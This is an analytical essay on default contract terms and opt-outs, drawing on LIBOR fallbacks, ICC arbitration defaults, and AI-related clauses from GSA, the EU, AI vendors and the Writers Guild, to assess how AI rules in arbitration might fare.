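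Most of these contracts use definitions from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. In July 2016, international regulators asked ISDA to write better fallbacks, meaning rates that take over if the original disappears. Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective* says the work took four and a half years. Fieldfisher's *The ISDA IBOR Protocol* explains that the new terms replace LIBOR with a rate based on actual overnight lending, plus a standard adjustment for the usual difference between the two.

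ISDA changed the default for new trades. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Implementation Date for ISDA IBOR Fallbacks Protocol Approaches* (2021), every trade from 25 January 2021 that used the 2006 definitions included the fallbacks unless the parties specifically excluded them.

Old trades were harder to update because ISDA treated them as using the definitions as they stood on the day of the trade, so a later supplement could not change them. ISDA therefore offered a protocol, a single document that firms could join, which amended an old contract only if both firms had joined. The sensor companies' arbitration clause, by contrast, picks up later changes, because KCAB International's current edition applies to any case that starts now.

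The protocol saved firms a great deal of negotiation. Treliant's *The ISDA IBOR Protocol Effective Date Has Just Passed* reports that more than 12,000 firms in nearly 80 jurisdictions had joined by the start date. Those firms form about 72 million possible pairs. Most pairs have no trades with each other, but even a small fraction would have had too many contracts to amend one by one. The protocol also leaves gaps, because it changes a contract only if both sides join. If 80% of firms join and trades are spread evenly among all firms, it reaches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of old contracts.

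Joining was voluntary, but the choice was less free than the choice to exclude the sales convention. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority repeatedly urged firms to join, and ISDA announced a list of major firms that had joined early to encourage others to follow. Treliant noticed a rush in the final week. The 12,000 figure reflects what firms do under a deadline with regulators watching, and it doesn't measure how many excluded the fallbacks from new trades.

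Private agreement still left many contracts without a usable rate, including loans and bonds that ISDA's protocol did not cover. In March 2022, the United States enacted the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act for contracts under American law. When the main dollar LIBOR rates ended in mid-2023, the Act replaced them with a rate chosen by the Federal Reserve in contracts that had no workable fallback. For derivatives, the Federal Reserve chose the rate from ISDA's protocol, so firms that had never joined the protocol got much the same result as those that had. Parties could agree in writing to opt out of the Act, so it was also a default rule.

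Brattle's *Understanding IBOR Benchmark Fallbacks* describes how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gave old contracts more time by having three dollar rates published in a "synthetic" form until 30 September 2024, while barring the firms it regulates from using them in new trades.

### What this means for an AI rule

Firms kept the fair price rules when the people who would have had to propose a change liked them, or when little depended on the result. A default that protects confidential documents from public chatbots will probably survive for both reasons, since lawyers don't want to remove it and most contracts never lead to a case. A duty to disclose AI use in legal drafting is much more likely to be excluded. The law firms that would bear the duty also write the arbitration clauses, and each firm needs to decide only once to exclude it. Drafters would then copy the excluding sentence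 into other contracts, including those under rulebooks that contain no such duty, as they did with the sentence excluding the sales convention.

An arbitral institution can watch for opt-outs becoming boilerplate, because a claimant normally files the arbitration agreement with its claim. If the same exclusion sentence begins to appear in contracts from unrelated industries, it has probably become part of the standard templates. Asking a few of the firms why they added the sentence would show whether the rule is bad or merely unfamiliar.

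Whether a term gets updated depends more on who controls the text. ISDA could replace a term because one body published the definitions, everyone knew roughly when LIBOR would end, and the change did not obviously favour either side of a trade. Nobody owned the *pari passu* clause, so each government would have had to fix its own copy. This is a strong reason to put an AI rule in an institution's rulebook instead of in model wording that parties paste into their contracts. If a court gave the rule an absurd meaning, the institution could correct it in the next edition, and the correction would apply to the sensor companies' old contract. Pasted wording would stay the same until both companies agreed to change it.

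## How earlier arbitral defaults fared

Arbitral institutions have added defaults to their rulebooks before, and the lawyers who decided whether to keep them are the same ones who would decide whether to keep an AI rule. The table lists five of these defaults. "ICSID" is the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states.

| Default | Start | What happens if nobody acts | Way out | Known departures |
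|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC emergency arbitrator | 2012 | Either party can seek an urgent order before the tribunal exists | Both parties agree to exclude it or choose another such procedure | No count |
| ICC expedited procedure | 2017 | Small claims go to a sole arbitrator, with an award due in six months | Both parties agree, or the ICC's Court removes the case | 31 opt-outs and 17 removals by the end of 2024 |
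| ICC publication of awards | 2019 | The ICC may publish the award after two years | One party objects | No count |
| ICSID publication of awards | 2022 | ICSID publishes the full award | One party objects within 60 days | No count |
| UN transparency rules | 2014 | Documents and hearings are public in cases under newer treaties | The states that make the treaty agree otherwise | No count |

### Emergency arbitrators

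A tribunal takes weeks to form at best. A party that needed an order sooner, for example to stop the other side from selling disputed machinery, used to have to ask a national court. In 1990 the ICC began to offer a private referee for such requests, but only to parties that had specifically agreed to the referee rules. The first case came more than ten years later, in 2001 (Gaillard, 2006, *ICC Pre-Arbitral Referee*). Carlevaris and Feris (2014), who then ran the ICC Court's secretariat, counted 14 cases in 24 years.

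In 2012 the ICC put a similar procedure into its main rules as a default for new agreements. An emergency arbitrator hears each request and normally decides within 15 days. Parties had filed ten applications by May 2014 and 287 by the end of 2025, according to the ICC (2026). That averages about 20 a year, compared with fewer than one a year for the referee.

The default probably doesn't explain all of that 35-fold difference. Carlevaris and Feris suspect that the word "referee" also deterred users, because it left doubt about whether the decision counted as arbitration. Hanessian and Dosman, in *Songs of Innocence and Experience*, point out that email made such fast proceedings much easier to run. But hardly anyone chose the old procedure, even though it remained available throughout.

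The ICC does not appear to have published a count of contracts that exclude the emergency arbitrator. ICC's *Emergency Arbitrator Proceedings* (2019) covers the first 80 applications, which the President of the ICC's Court had to screen. The President rejected two outright and two in part, because a company had not signed the arbitration agreement or because the agreement was too old. None was rejected because of an opt-out. This is weak evidence that opt-outs are rare, since an application costs US$40,000 and few companies would pay that to invoke a procedure their own contract excludes.

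Companies also have little reason to exclude the emergency arbitrator rule. The ICC received 30 emergency arbitrator applications in 2025, compared with 881 new cases under its rules, and emergency arbitrators dismissed 15 of the 25 requests they decided that year. In 2024 they dismissed 12 of 17, according to HSF Kramer's *ICC 2024 case report caseloads* (2025). In the opt-out model, both the chance that the rule will matter and the loss from keeping it are small.

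The ICC started with a narrow emergency arbitrator procedure and widened it later. In 2012 a party could use the procedure only against companies that had signed the arbitration agreement, or their successors. The 2026 rules extend it to others if the President is satisfied that an agreement binding them may exist (ICC 2026). They also let an emergency arbitrator issue a preliminary order without first telling the other side. In 2019 an ICC task force had concluded that the rules of the time did not allow emergency orders without notice. An institution could introduce an AI rule in the same way, perhaps starting with arbitrators' use of AI to assess evidence and adding other tasks once it had seen some cases. Companies that did not opt out of the mild first version would then need to watch for later changes that strengthened it.

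The rules exclude parties from the emergency procedure if they have agreed on another procedure for urgent measures before arbitration, and this exclusion has caused confusion. Many construction contracts set up a dispute board, a panel that helps settle disagreements during the project, and some boards can order interim measures. The ICC secretariat's guide treats a board with that power as an implied opt-out. Commentators argue that the emergency procedure should stay available, because boards often consist of engineers, who may be less suited than lawyers to deciding on urgent measures, and because the board may not exist yet when the emergency arises. If an AI rule similarly excluded parties with "any other agreement on technology", they could argue over whether any data-security clause in their contract counted as an opt-out.

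### Thirty-one opt-outs in eight years

The ICC's expedited procedure is much better documented. It has applied by default to small claims under ICC arbitration agreements made since March 2017. Parties can opt out by copying a sentence the ICC publishes: "The Expedited Procedure Provisions shall not apply." This takes almost no effort, so the procedure is a good test of whether parties leave a default when leaving is easy.

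ICC's *Expedited Procedure Provisions* (2026) counts 865 expedited cases up to the end of 2024. In 31 further cases the procedure would have applied, but the parties had agreed to opt out. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration Time and Cost Efficiency* puts the opt-out rate at 3.6%, which is 31 divided by 865. A better denominator leaves out the 141 cases in which the parties opted in, because they had no default to leave, and adds the 31 that left:

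31 ÷ (865 − 141 + 31) = 31 ÷ 755 ≈ 4.1%

The ICC's annual statistics give 127 opt-ins instead of 141, which barely changes the result. Parties kept the default in about 96% of the cases where they could have agreed to opt out, whereas perhaps half of American firms excluded the UN sales convention.

The opt-out rate among contracts could still be higher. These figures include an opt-out only if the contract leads to an ICC case and the claim is small enough for the procedure to apply. A company that excludes the procedure from a US$500 million construction contract and then has a US$60 million dispute is not among the 31. The figures are therefore least likely to include opt-outs from large deals, where lawyers have the most reason to add them.

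One party acting alone can also ask the ICC's Court to remove a case from the procedure. The Court considered removing 26 cases, some perhaps on its own initiative, and removed 17. So few parties may have asked because they needed the Court's approval. An AI rule could include a similar option, so that a party with a good reason to opt out would not need its opponent's consent.

Some parties opted in where the procedure did not apply by default. The vast majority of these opt-ins involved agreements older than the procedure, so the parties must have agreed to it later, presumably in most cases after their dispute had begun. Companies in a dispute can evidently still cooperate when a change saves both of them money. They might well agree to machine transcription of a hearing, but they are much less likely to accept a duty to disclose AI use if disclosure would help only one side.

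By a rough calculation, at most about 13% of parties opted in to the ICC's expedited procedure when it did not apply automatically. The ICC registered 4,165 cases from 2020 to 2024, and about 40% of its caseload involves less than US$4 million, which suggests some 1,670 small cases. It ran 719 expedited cases in those years. If all 141 opt-ins fell in that period, 578 of the expedited cases were automatic, which leaves about 1,090 small cases where the parties had to opt in. The automatic cases differ from the others in the age of their contracts and probably in other ways, and some opt-ins involved large claims. But 96% of parties keep the procedure when it is the default, far more than the 13% at most who choose it otherwise, so it owes most of its use to being the default.

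Defaults that cover only new agreements spread slowly. In 2025, about 317 new ICC cases (36%) involved US$3 million or less, but the expedited procedure applied automatically to only 158. Since opt-outs are rare, most of the others probably came from contracts too old for the default to cover. After eight years, the default covered about half of the small cases. An AI rule adopted in 2027 that also covered only new agreements might not reach half of its intended cases until about 2035, and its drafters would surely want to rewrite it by then.

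For agreements made since 1 June 2026, the procedure's ceiling is US$4 million, up from US$3 million. Claims up to the new ceiling made up 41% of new cases in 2025, five percentage points more than claims up to the old one. At the present caseload, the change will eventually add about 45 cases a year. White & Case's *Faster, smarter, stronger* suggests that companies consider whether to opt out in new contracts, so the opt-out rate may rise as the procedure covers larger claims.

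The ICC's new highly expedited track will test the opposite design, because it applies only if all parties choose it. It has no ceiling on the amount in dispute, the award is due within three months of the first case management conference, and the parties can agree to do without written reasons. Going by the referee procedure, few parties will choose it. It does have some advantages over that procedure, because it is part of the main rules and comes with a model clause (ICC, 2026). Georgia's printed takeover option also attracted more companies than having no option at all. The track's first few years of figures will be useful to anyone who would rather offer an AI protocol than impose one.

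### Publication unless somebody objects

Many companies choose arbitration because it is private, so it was bold of the ICC to publish awards by default. According to a notice quoted by International Arbitration Attorney, the ICC's secretariat tells parties that it may publish the whole of any final award made since 1 January 2019, no less than two years later. The parties can agree on a longer or shorter wait. Daily Jus' *Increased Transparency Under the New ICSID Rules* (2022) explains that a party can also object or ask the ICC to remove the names. In a statement from the ICC (2021), Alexis Mourre, then president of the ICC's Court, described the practice as publication "on an opt-out basis".

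This default differs from the expedited procedure in that one party can opt out without the other's consent and that the ICC created it through its guidance note instead of its rules. Wolters Kluwer's *Revised ICC Note to Parties and Tribunals* (2019) singled out the change as of particular interest to users who had chosen arbitration for its privacy. The note covers every ICC arbitration, whichever edition of the rules governs it, and whether the default applies depends on the date of the award. A company that signed its contract in 2005 therefore had to object if it wanted its 2019 award kept private. An institution could set a default on AI through a note in the same way, and the default would apply to existing contracts immediately.

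ICSID had less freedom, because its founding treaty forbids it to publish an award without the parties' consent. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Some Highlights of the Amended ICSID Arbitration Rules* (2022) describes the stages by which ICSID moved towards publication. From 1984 it could publish excerpts of the legal reasoning without consent, and from 2006 it had to. Since 2022, Rule 62 in ICSID's *Chapter X* has treated the parties as consenting to full publication unless one objects in writing within 60 days after ICSID sends out the award. If a party objects, ICSID publishes only excerpts.

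States argued about whether silence could satisfy a treaty that requires consent. The drafters proposed treating silence as consent, dropped the idea from the next version and then restored it, according to Mondaq's *ICSID member states approve amended 2022 arbitration rules*. They restored it on the understanding that a party could opt out with a "bare objection", without giving reasons.

Nobody seems to have published figures showing how much these changes increased publication. Before 2022, if one party to an ICSID case ignored a request for consent, the public saw excerpts of the award, and now it sees the whole award. But many parties may have consented under the old rule anyway, and those that care most about secrecy will object under the new one. The ICC's description of its scheme doesn't give the number of awards or objections. Both institutions receive every objection, so they could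 easily publish a yearly count. An institution that adopted an AI default should publish one from the start.

The UN's transparency rules, which took effect on 1 April 2014, open most documents and hearings to the public in disputes between investors and states. For claims under the UNCITRAL arbitration rules, they apply by default if the treaty dates from then or later. The states making the treaty can exclude them, but the investor and the state in a particular dispute generally cannot. Under older treaties, which make up most investment treaties, the rules apply only if the states or the parties to the dispute opt in. A separate UN convention lets states opt in for many old treaties at once, but few have ratified it.

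In 2026 the ICC decided against making confidentiality the default for parties as well as arbitrators, a default that the LCIA and the institutions in Singapore and Hong Kong have. The ICC (2026) explains that its users differ too much, since states and disputes of public interest may need openness. International Arbitration Attorney adds that companies would have had to negotiate their way out of a general duty, which would have made matters more complex. The new rules therefore bind only arbitrators to confidentiality. An ICC arbitrator who pastes the case file into a public chatbot probably breaches them, but a party that does the same breaches them only if it has agreed to confidentiality or the tribunal has ordered it.

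### How provisions spread

Other institutions usually adopt a successful provision, though this can take decades. The dates below for emergency arbitrators come from Hanessian and Dosman, and those for expedited procedures come from the ICC's 2026 report. The dates for early dismissal, which lets a tribunal throw out hopeless claims quickly, come from Cleary Gottlieb's *ICC releases revised arbitration rules effective June 1 2026*.

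| Provision | Spread |
|---|---|
| Emergency arbitrator | American Arbitration Association's international division 2006; SCC and SIAC 2010; ICC and Swiss Rules 2012; Hong Kong 2013; LCIA 2014; CIETAC 2015 |
| Expedited procedure | CIETAC 1995; Beijing 1996; Swiss Rules 2004; SIAC 2010; KCAB 2011; Hong Kong 2013; ICC 2017 |
| Early dismissal | ICSID 2006; SIAC 2016; Hong Kong 2018; LCIA 2020; ICC 2026 |

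Emergency arbitrators became standard in about nine years, though not everywhere. Vienna's arbitral institution considered the procedure in 2013 and declined to adopt it, reportedly in part because its drafters doubted that courts would enforce the orders. The leading Brazilian institutions had not adopted it by 2016. Institutions also differed on whether the procedure should cover contracts signed before it was introduced. The SCC and Swiss versions applied to any new case, while the ICC and LCIA versions applied only to new agreements. The American Arbitration Association's international division started with new agreements and later extended the procedure to all cases.

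Competition for cases is one explanation. Lawyers choose an institution when they draft a contract, and they can easily compare rulebooks. *Emergency arbitrators* (2014) took the LCIA's adoption of the procedure as confirmation that users increasingly expected it. The ICC claims that its expedited procedure may have led rivals to offer even shorter ones. The dates are at least consistent with this. SIAC introduced a streamlined procedure in 2025, KCAB International followed with its three-month track in January 2026, and the ICC introduced its own three-month track in June. SIAC's new procedure handled 60 cases in its first year, according to Daily Jus' *Where the Arbitration Market Is Heading* (2026).

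Copying is the other explanation. Adapting a rule that a respected rival has already tried is easier and safer for a drafting committee than inventing one. Troutman describes the ICC's early-dismissal rule as bringing it into line with other institutions. Emergency arbitrator provisions also spread before there was evidence that parties used them much. The ICC had received only ten applications by mid-2014, and Hanessian and Dosman found at least 175 worldwide in the ten years to August 2016. Institutions seem to have wanted the provision whether or not many parties needed it. That fits copying, but it also fits competition if lawyers compare institutions' features without checking how often parties use them.

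Which AI rules spread depends on whether institutions mainly compete with or copy each other. If they mainly compete, they will adopt rules that appeal to the lawyers who choose the institution. Faster procedures appeal to clients, and lawyers can advertise them. A duty to disclose AI use in legal drafting gives those lawyers extra work, so an institution that adopts one alone may fear losing cases to a rival. A ban on arbitrators delegating their decisions to AI carries less of that risk, because the burden falls on arbitrators and most users support it. If institutions mainly copy, a well-drafted rule from one large institution could spread, along with any mistakes in it, even if few users had asked for it.

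If default bans like the one in New Zealand's 2026 practice note spread as fast as emergency arbitration did, they would become standard in about 2035. It could happen sooner, since AI guidance spread from California to Stockholm, Beijing and London in about a year. But the ICC and the American Arbitration Association both offered opt-in versions of emergency relief years before they or their affiliates made it a default, and AI guidance may be a similar first stage before default rules.

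### What institutions can't see

These precedents suggest that most parties would keep an AI default if the burden were small, and that few would choose the same rule from a list of options. They are weak evidence of whether anyone would obey it.

An arbitral institution can largely carry out the earlier defaults itself. The ICC appoints the sole arbitrator in an expedited case, receives the application for an emergency order and publishes the award. A company that dislikes one of these defaults has to opt out, object or go along with it. But an arbitrator can secretly break a ban on using AI to assess evidence, so a low opt-out rate for an AI rule could mean either that people accept it or that they ignore it.

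Arbitrators sometimes miss deadlines even when the institution tracks them and can cut the arbitrators' pay. Of the 461 expedited awards that the ICC issued up to 2024, 63% arrived on or around the six-month deadline, and the ICC reduced the arbitrator's fee for delay in 33 cases. There were good reasons for some of the delays. Even so, arbitrators are unlikely to comply more often with a rule that nobody can track.

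AI rules most resemble earlier arbitral defaults when the institution can administer them itself. An institution that supplies the transcription system knows which cases use it and can switch it off when a party objects. It could also approve particular research tools for arbitrators and record when they use them, although it would not see their use of other tools.

Where no record exists, an institution could create one. Every prospective ICC arbitrator already signs a statement of acceptance, availability, impartiality and independence, and the ICC invites parties, lawyers and arbitrators to fill in a confidential evaluation form at the end of each case. The statement could ask what AI the arbitrator plans to use, and the form could ask what AI people actually used. Some arbitrators would lie, but signing a false statement is riskier than staying silent. Differences between the two sets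 of answers would show the institution where its rule was failing.

Publishing awards would also help, because anyone could then look up the citations, and an arbitrator who relied on invented cases would risk discovery by strangers as well as by the losing party. The two-year wait makes this check slow, though.

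## Standard contracts: who writes the AI terms and who can refuse them

Most standard contracts come from drafters with more to gain than an arbitral institution, which has little stake in which side wins a case. A government buying software, a guild of authors and a company selling a chatbot all write terms for deals to which they or their members are a party. The other side can refuse, but it may lose the sale, the job or the use of the product.

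That loss belongs in c, the cost of leaving a default, and it can be far larger than a lawyer's bill. Suppose a software firm earns $400,000 a year from a government contract and would pay $30,000 to remove one AI term. If the agency would cancel the contract rather than change the term, the firm will sign. We can infer from its signature that it prefers this contract to none, but very little about whether it likes the term.

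### The American government's clause

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for American federal agencies, wrote a standard clause on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Under an early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the official who signs for the government "must insert the clause" in contracts for AI capabilities, which makes it a condition of the deal for sellers.

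The final version of the GSA's AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or an office tool in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Vendors are used to having their own terms of service prevail, but the clause overrides any that conflict with it, including click-through terms.

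Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) points out that AI vendors' standard terms are non-negotiable, yet the government's clause overrides them. A small company that sells the government a help desk built on a large lab's model may therefore have to make promises that the lab never made to the company.

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the June 2026 draft, which gives the government ownership of everything its staff type into the model and everything the model produces. The draft bars the contractor from using any of this material to train, fine-tune or improve a model, or to guide its own marketing. The contractor keeps ownership of the model and of material it had before the contract. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) goes through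 the changes in the final version and mentions no loosening of the training ban.

Under the main disclosure duties, a contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens the model's safeguards or makes its output worse, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

The clause mostly does not cover the contractor's own use of AI, because it is "self-deleting" if LLM use is limited to the contractor's internal systems. A consultancy that uses its in-house chatbot to draft a report for an agency therefore seems to have no duty under this clause to disclose it, though other rules on government data may still apply. By default, the contractor may use such a tool without disclosure, and only the buyer's contracting officer can make the clause apply, by identifying the tool.

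Existing contractors have a limited choice. In April 2026, when GSA was planning to add an earlier draft of the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule (a catalogue of long-term contracts open to all agencies), the law firm Bradley (2026) warned that contractors would have 60 days to accept the change or risk losing their contracts. GSA later scheduled the final clause for the Schedule's update of 6 November. KCAB International's new rules apply to old contracts without anyone's signature, so the American contractors formally have more say, but this would make little difference to a firm that depends on federal sales.

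### What the sellers changed before anyone signed

A single contractor has little influence over the clause, but contractors as a group had considerable influence while GSA was still drafting it. The agency took two rounds of comments and received more than 75 in the summer of 2026. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a significant share of GSA's sales, submitted *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, August 2026).

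| Point | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | No intentional partisan or ideological judgments in the model or its configuration | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Duties passed down the supply chain | To firms in four defined roles | Only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vetting of subcontractors | Due diligence | "Best efforts" |
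| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension of the model | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |

Sellers won the first two points outright. The cap also helps them, since a contractor on a $2 million order can now owe at most $500,000 for removing the system. The change in the last row went against sellers, since "best efforts" is arguably stricter than due diligence.

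Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", which is close to the rule on subcontractors that GSA adopted. GSA also relaxed the requirements on foreign control for fully open models, whose code, weights and training data are all public. It did not do so for models with only public weights, so organised sellers did not get everything. GSA also listened to people other than sellers. Its new definition of information that reveals how the government uses AI resembles a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University.

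A company that dislikes standard terms often has its best chance to opt out during the comment period, which favours firms that have a Washington office or belong to an association. A start-up that first sells to the government in 2027 will find the wording settled.

The June draft also shows how far a strong buyer can push its own interest. Vendors usually decide what customers may do with their models, but this draft barred a model from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though it could not require the vendor to retrain the model. Burr & Forman discusses the earlier draft in the context of the government's public split with Anthropic, an AI company.

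### Templates without a government's buying power

The EU also publishes AI contract clauses for public buyers, but nobody has to use them. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding templates, updated on 5 March 2025 to match the AI Act. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk systems, a light version that buyers can adapt for other systems, and a commentary.

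The templates protect the buyer's data by default. In the European Commission's high-risk text (2025), the public body's data sets include those it hands over, those created under the contract, and modified versions of either. The supplier may use them only to perform the contract unless the two sides agree otherwise. According to Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, both versions have an article on data governance meant to reduce privacy risks. The full version's disclosure terms largely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the supplier has to document how its system works.

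A city council can choose whether to use the template and can edit it before asking for bids, but a supplier that wants the work has little room to change it. If the council needs one particular product and the vendor has thousands of other customers, the vendor can decline the council's form and offer its own. GSA can press vendors to accept its clause because they want access to the whole federal market, and a small town that copies the wording does not gain the same bargaining power.

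IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* reports that the clauses are also becoming a source of best practice for private contracts. Large companies with procurement departments are likely to gain most, because they can insist on the terms. If a small firm put the same clauses in its order, the vendor could respond with its own standard form instead.

### Professional bodies and authors

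Some standard terms come from bodies outside the deal. From March 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors requires its members, who value buildings and manage construction costs, to tell clients in writing and in advance when they will use AI in work where it makes a material difference. A client can object to the use of AI before signing. The surveyor cannot drop the notice, because it is a professional duty as well as a term of the engagement.

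Common Paper, which publishes free technology contracts written by a committee of lawyers, chose a looser rule on training. Under version 2 of its *Cloud Service Agreement*, customer content "may be used to develop, train, or enhance" the provider's AI models if the provider aggregates it and makes reasonable efforts to remove identifying details. This compromise wording applies unless both sides agree to delete it, so a customer that signs without reading it has given permission.

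The Authors Guild, which represents American book authors, has a model clause that bars publishers from training AI on a book, or licensing it for training, without the author's express permission. The Guild's other suggested terms would stop publishers from requiring authors to use generative AI and would require authors to disclose AI-generated text in a manuscript.

These terms protect only authors who can get them into a contract. A bestselling novelist's agent may get them easily, but a first-time author with one offer may prefer not to raise the subject, for the same reason that the athlete in Spier's example never asks for an injury guarantee. Because most book authors are self-employed, American antitrust law makes it hard for them to bargain as a group.

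### Chatbot users and the training switch

AI vendors write different terms for businesses and consumers, even when the product is much the same. The large American labs generally promise business customers that they will not train on their data without their agreement, while consumer terms usually allow training unless the user opts out.

Anthropic adopted this pattern on 28 August 2025. Until then it had generally not trained its Claude models on consumers' chats. Under the new terms it would train on new and resumed chats and coding sessions unless the user objected, and would keep them for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large button for accepting the terms and a smaller switch for training, which was already on. To keep using Claude, they had to choose within about a month, a deadline later extended to 8 October.

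This opt-out is relatively easy to use. It takes one click, nobody else has to agree, and the user keeps access to the service. Everyone who kept using Claude had to go through the screen, whereas many companies announce such changes by email. However, Anthropic preselected the answer it wanted and made the other one less prominent. A user who opts out later also cannot withdraw chats already used to train a finished model.

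The difference between the two sets of terms could matter to the sensor companies. If an engineer pastes a confidential design into the company's business account, the vendor has normally promised not to train on it, but a design pasted into a personal account may end up in the training data unless the training setting is off.

Vendors are more protective of their own material. Both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using a chatbot's output to build competing models, and an ordinary user cannot opt out of that term. Vendors also set the rules on AI use and disclosure. For instance, Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that give consumers advice in fields such as law and medicine to disclose that AI helped.

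Meta's case suggests that a training default can be far from what users want. In May 2025, Meta began training its models on public posts by adults in the EU, after sending users notices with a link to an objection form. The privacy group noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted the company to use their data for AI. Noyb often opposes Meta in court, but even allowing for its interest in the result, Meta's default is hardly majoritarian.

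Neither company appears to have published an opt-out rate. A low rate at Meta would be hard to interpret, because people can object only if they notice the message, understand it and find the form. Someone who scrolled past the notice has not agreed in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's rate would be more informative because its users had the switch in front of them, though some surely clicked the large button just to get back to work.

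### A rule that screenwriters cannot sign away

American film and television writers instead bargain through a union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA). Its Minimum Basic Agreement with the studios covers every writer they hire for this work. Under Article 9, in the 2020 edition published by the WGA, a writer may negotiate better terms, except on screen credits, but not worse ones. Only the Guild has "the right to waive any of the provisions" for an individual writer.

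The agreement has included rules on AI since 2023, when the writers ended a strike of almost five months. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists them:

- A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require it.
- The company must tell the writer if any material it hands over contains AI-generated text.
- AI-generated text does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot give a writer a machine-made screenplay and pay only for a rewrite.

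Suppose a studio offers a new writer a job on condition that she drafts with its chatbot. If the rule against this were a default, the studio would put a waiver in the contract, and she would probably sign it. Under Article 9, the studio would also need the Guild's agreement, so the rule protects her even if she is afraid to refuse or doesn't know it exists.

The agreement is much weaker on training. It leaves open whether studios may use scripts to train AI, and the Guild reserves the right to argue that they may not. In 2026 the Guild won a notice requirement, set out in the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026). A studio must tell the Guild in writing if an unaffiliated company pays it to license scripts for training a "public-facing commercially available" system that creates new outputs. If the Guild asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

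Those conditions exclude a studio that trains its own model on its scripts, since it has granted no licence to an outside company, and an outside system that never reaches the public. The Guild can raise such uses at the AI meetings it may request at least twice a year. The memorandum requires only a discussion, although the Guild's web page could give the impression that the notice must include payment for writers. The WGA's summary also describes the requirement as a discussion, and the memorandum prevails if it differs from the summary.

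The minimum terms have removed only some of the pressure on individual writers. The Guild tells writers to refuse if a studio asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, because a transcript amounts to free written material. A writer who wants the job still has to refuse the studio herself, which the terms are supposed to spare her from doing.

Giving one body the power to waive has drawbacks. A writer who would happily use the studio's chatbot for a higher fee cannot agree on her own to a binding requirement to use it. The Guild can also give up protections for every writer its agreement covers. At the producers' request, the 2026 agreement waives a Californian law on workplace notices "to the full extent permitted by law", though the studios promise their best efforts to hand out the state's notice anyway.

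Writers approved the package by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90% in favour, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). That is far more consent than Meta's users gave, but the vote is weak evidence of support for the AI terms in particular, because the negotiations centred on the writers' health fund. The contract also applies to the 456 who voted no, and it runs until May 2030.

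The Guild also handles enforcement. Except in claims over a writer's pay, only the Guild and the company are parties to an arbitration under the 2020 text. A writer who suspects that a studio has passed off AI text as human work can report it and leave the Guild to pursue the case. An individual relying on a default rule would instead have to sue a possible future employer.

### Whom the drafter answers to

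Set side by side, the training rules mostly favour whoever wrote them.

| Standard terms | If nobody asks for a change | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause, June 2026 draft | The seller may not train on government data | The government |
| EU templates | The supplier may use public data sets only for the contract | The public body before it invites bids, or both sides |
| Common Paper's cloud agreement | The provider may train on aggregated, de-identified content | Both sides |
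| Authors Guild's model clause | The publisher may not train on the book | The author, by giving permission |
| Anthropic's consumer terms | Anthropic may train on chats | The user alone |
| Screenwriters' agreement | The right to train is in dispute, and studios must report some licences | The Guild and the studios |

Drafters that write for both sides are the hardest to predict. Schwartz and Scott offered a theory of them in *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995), which examined the two private bodies that draft model laws for American states. Most of the members who vote on a draft know little about its subject, so they depend on the committee and on whichever interest groups supply information. Schwartz and Scott argued that when one group dominates, it obtains precise rules in its favour, because precision leaves judges little room to take the gains away. When groups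 of similar strength compete, the body tends to produce vague standards or keep the law as it is.

For AI terms, this predicts firm wording where one interest is in control and soft wording where two conflict. GSA is only a rough test because it is a public agency, but it fits the pattern fairly well. The government cared most about being able to switch a model off, and the final clause lets it do so at any time. On political neutrality, where industry objected, a ban became a "reasonable efforts" requirement. KCAB International's article on AI only encourages a discussion. That could be because arbitrators and parties' lawyers wanted different things, but it could just as easily be because the drafters didn't know what AI would look like in ten years.

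The screenwriters' agreement fits less neatly with the pattern of strong opponents settling on vague terms. The Guild and the studios were strong opponents, and their terms on AI training are vague, but their rules on AI-written scripts are quite precise. One difference is that they bargained over a whole package. A union can accept less on pay to get a clear rule on AI, while members of a law-reform body who vote on one draft at a time have less to trade.

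The theory also suggests that if law firms and arbitrators make up an arbitral institution's rules committee, they are unlikely to adopt a precise duty to disclose their own AI use. They are more likely to adopt a vague one, even if the companies that pay for arbitrations would have preferred a precise one.

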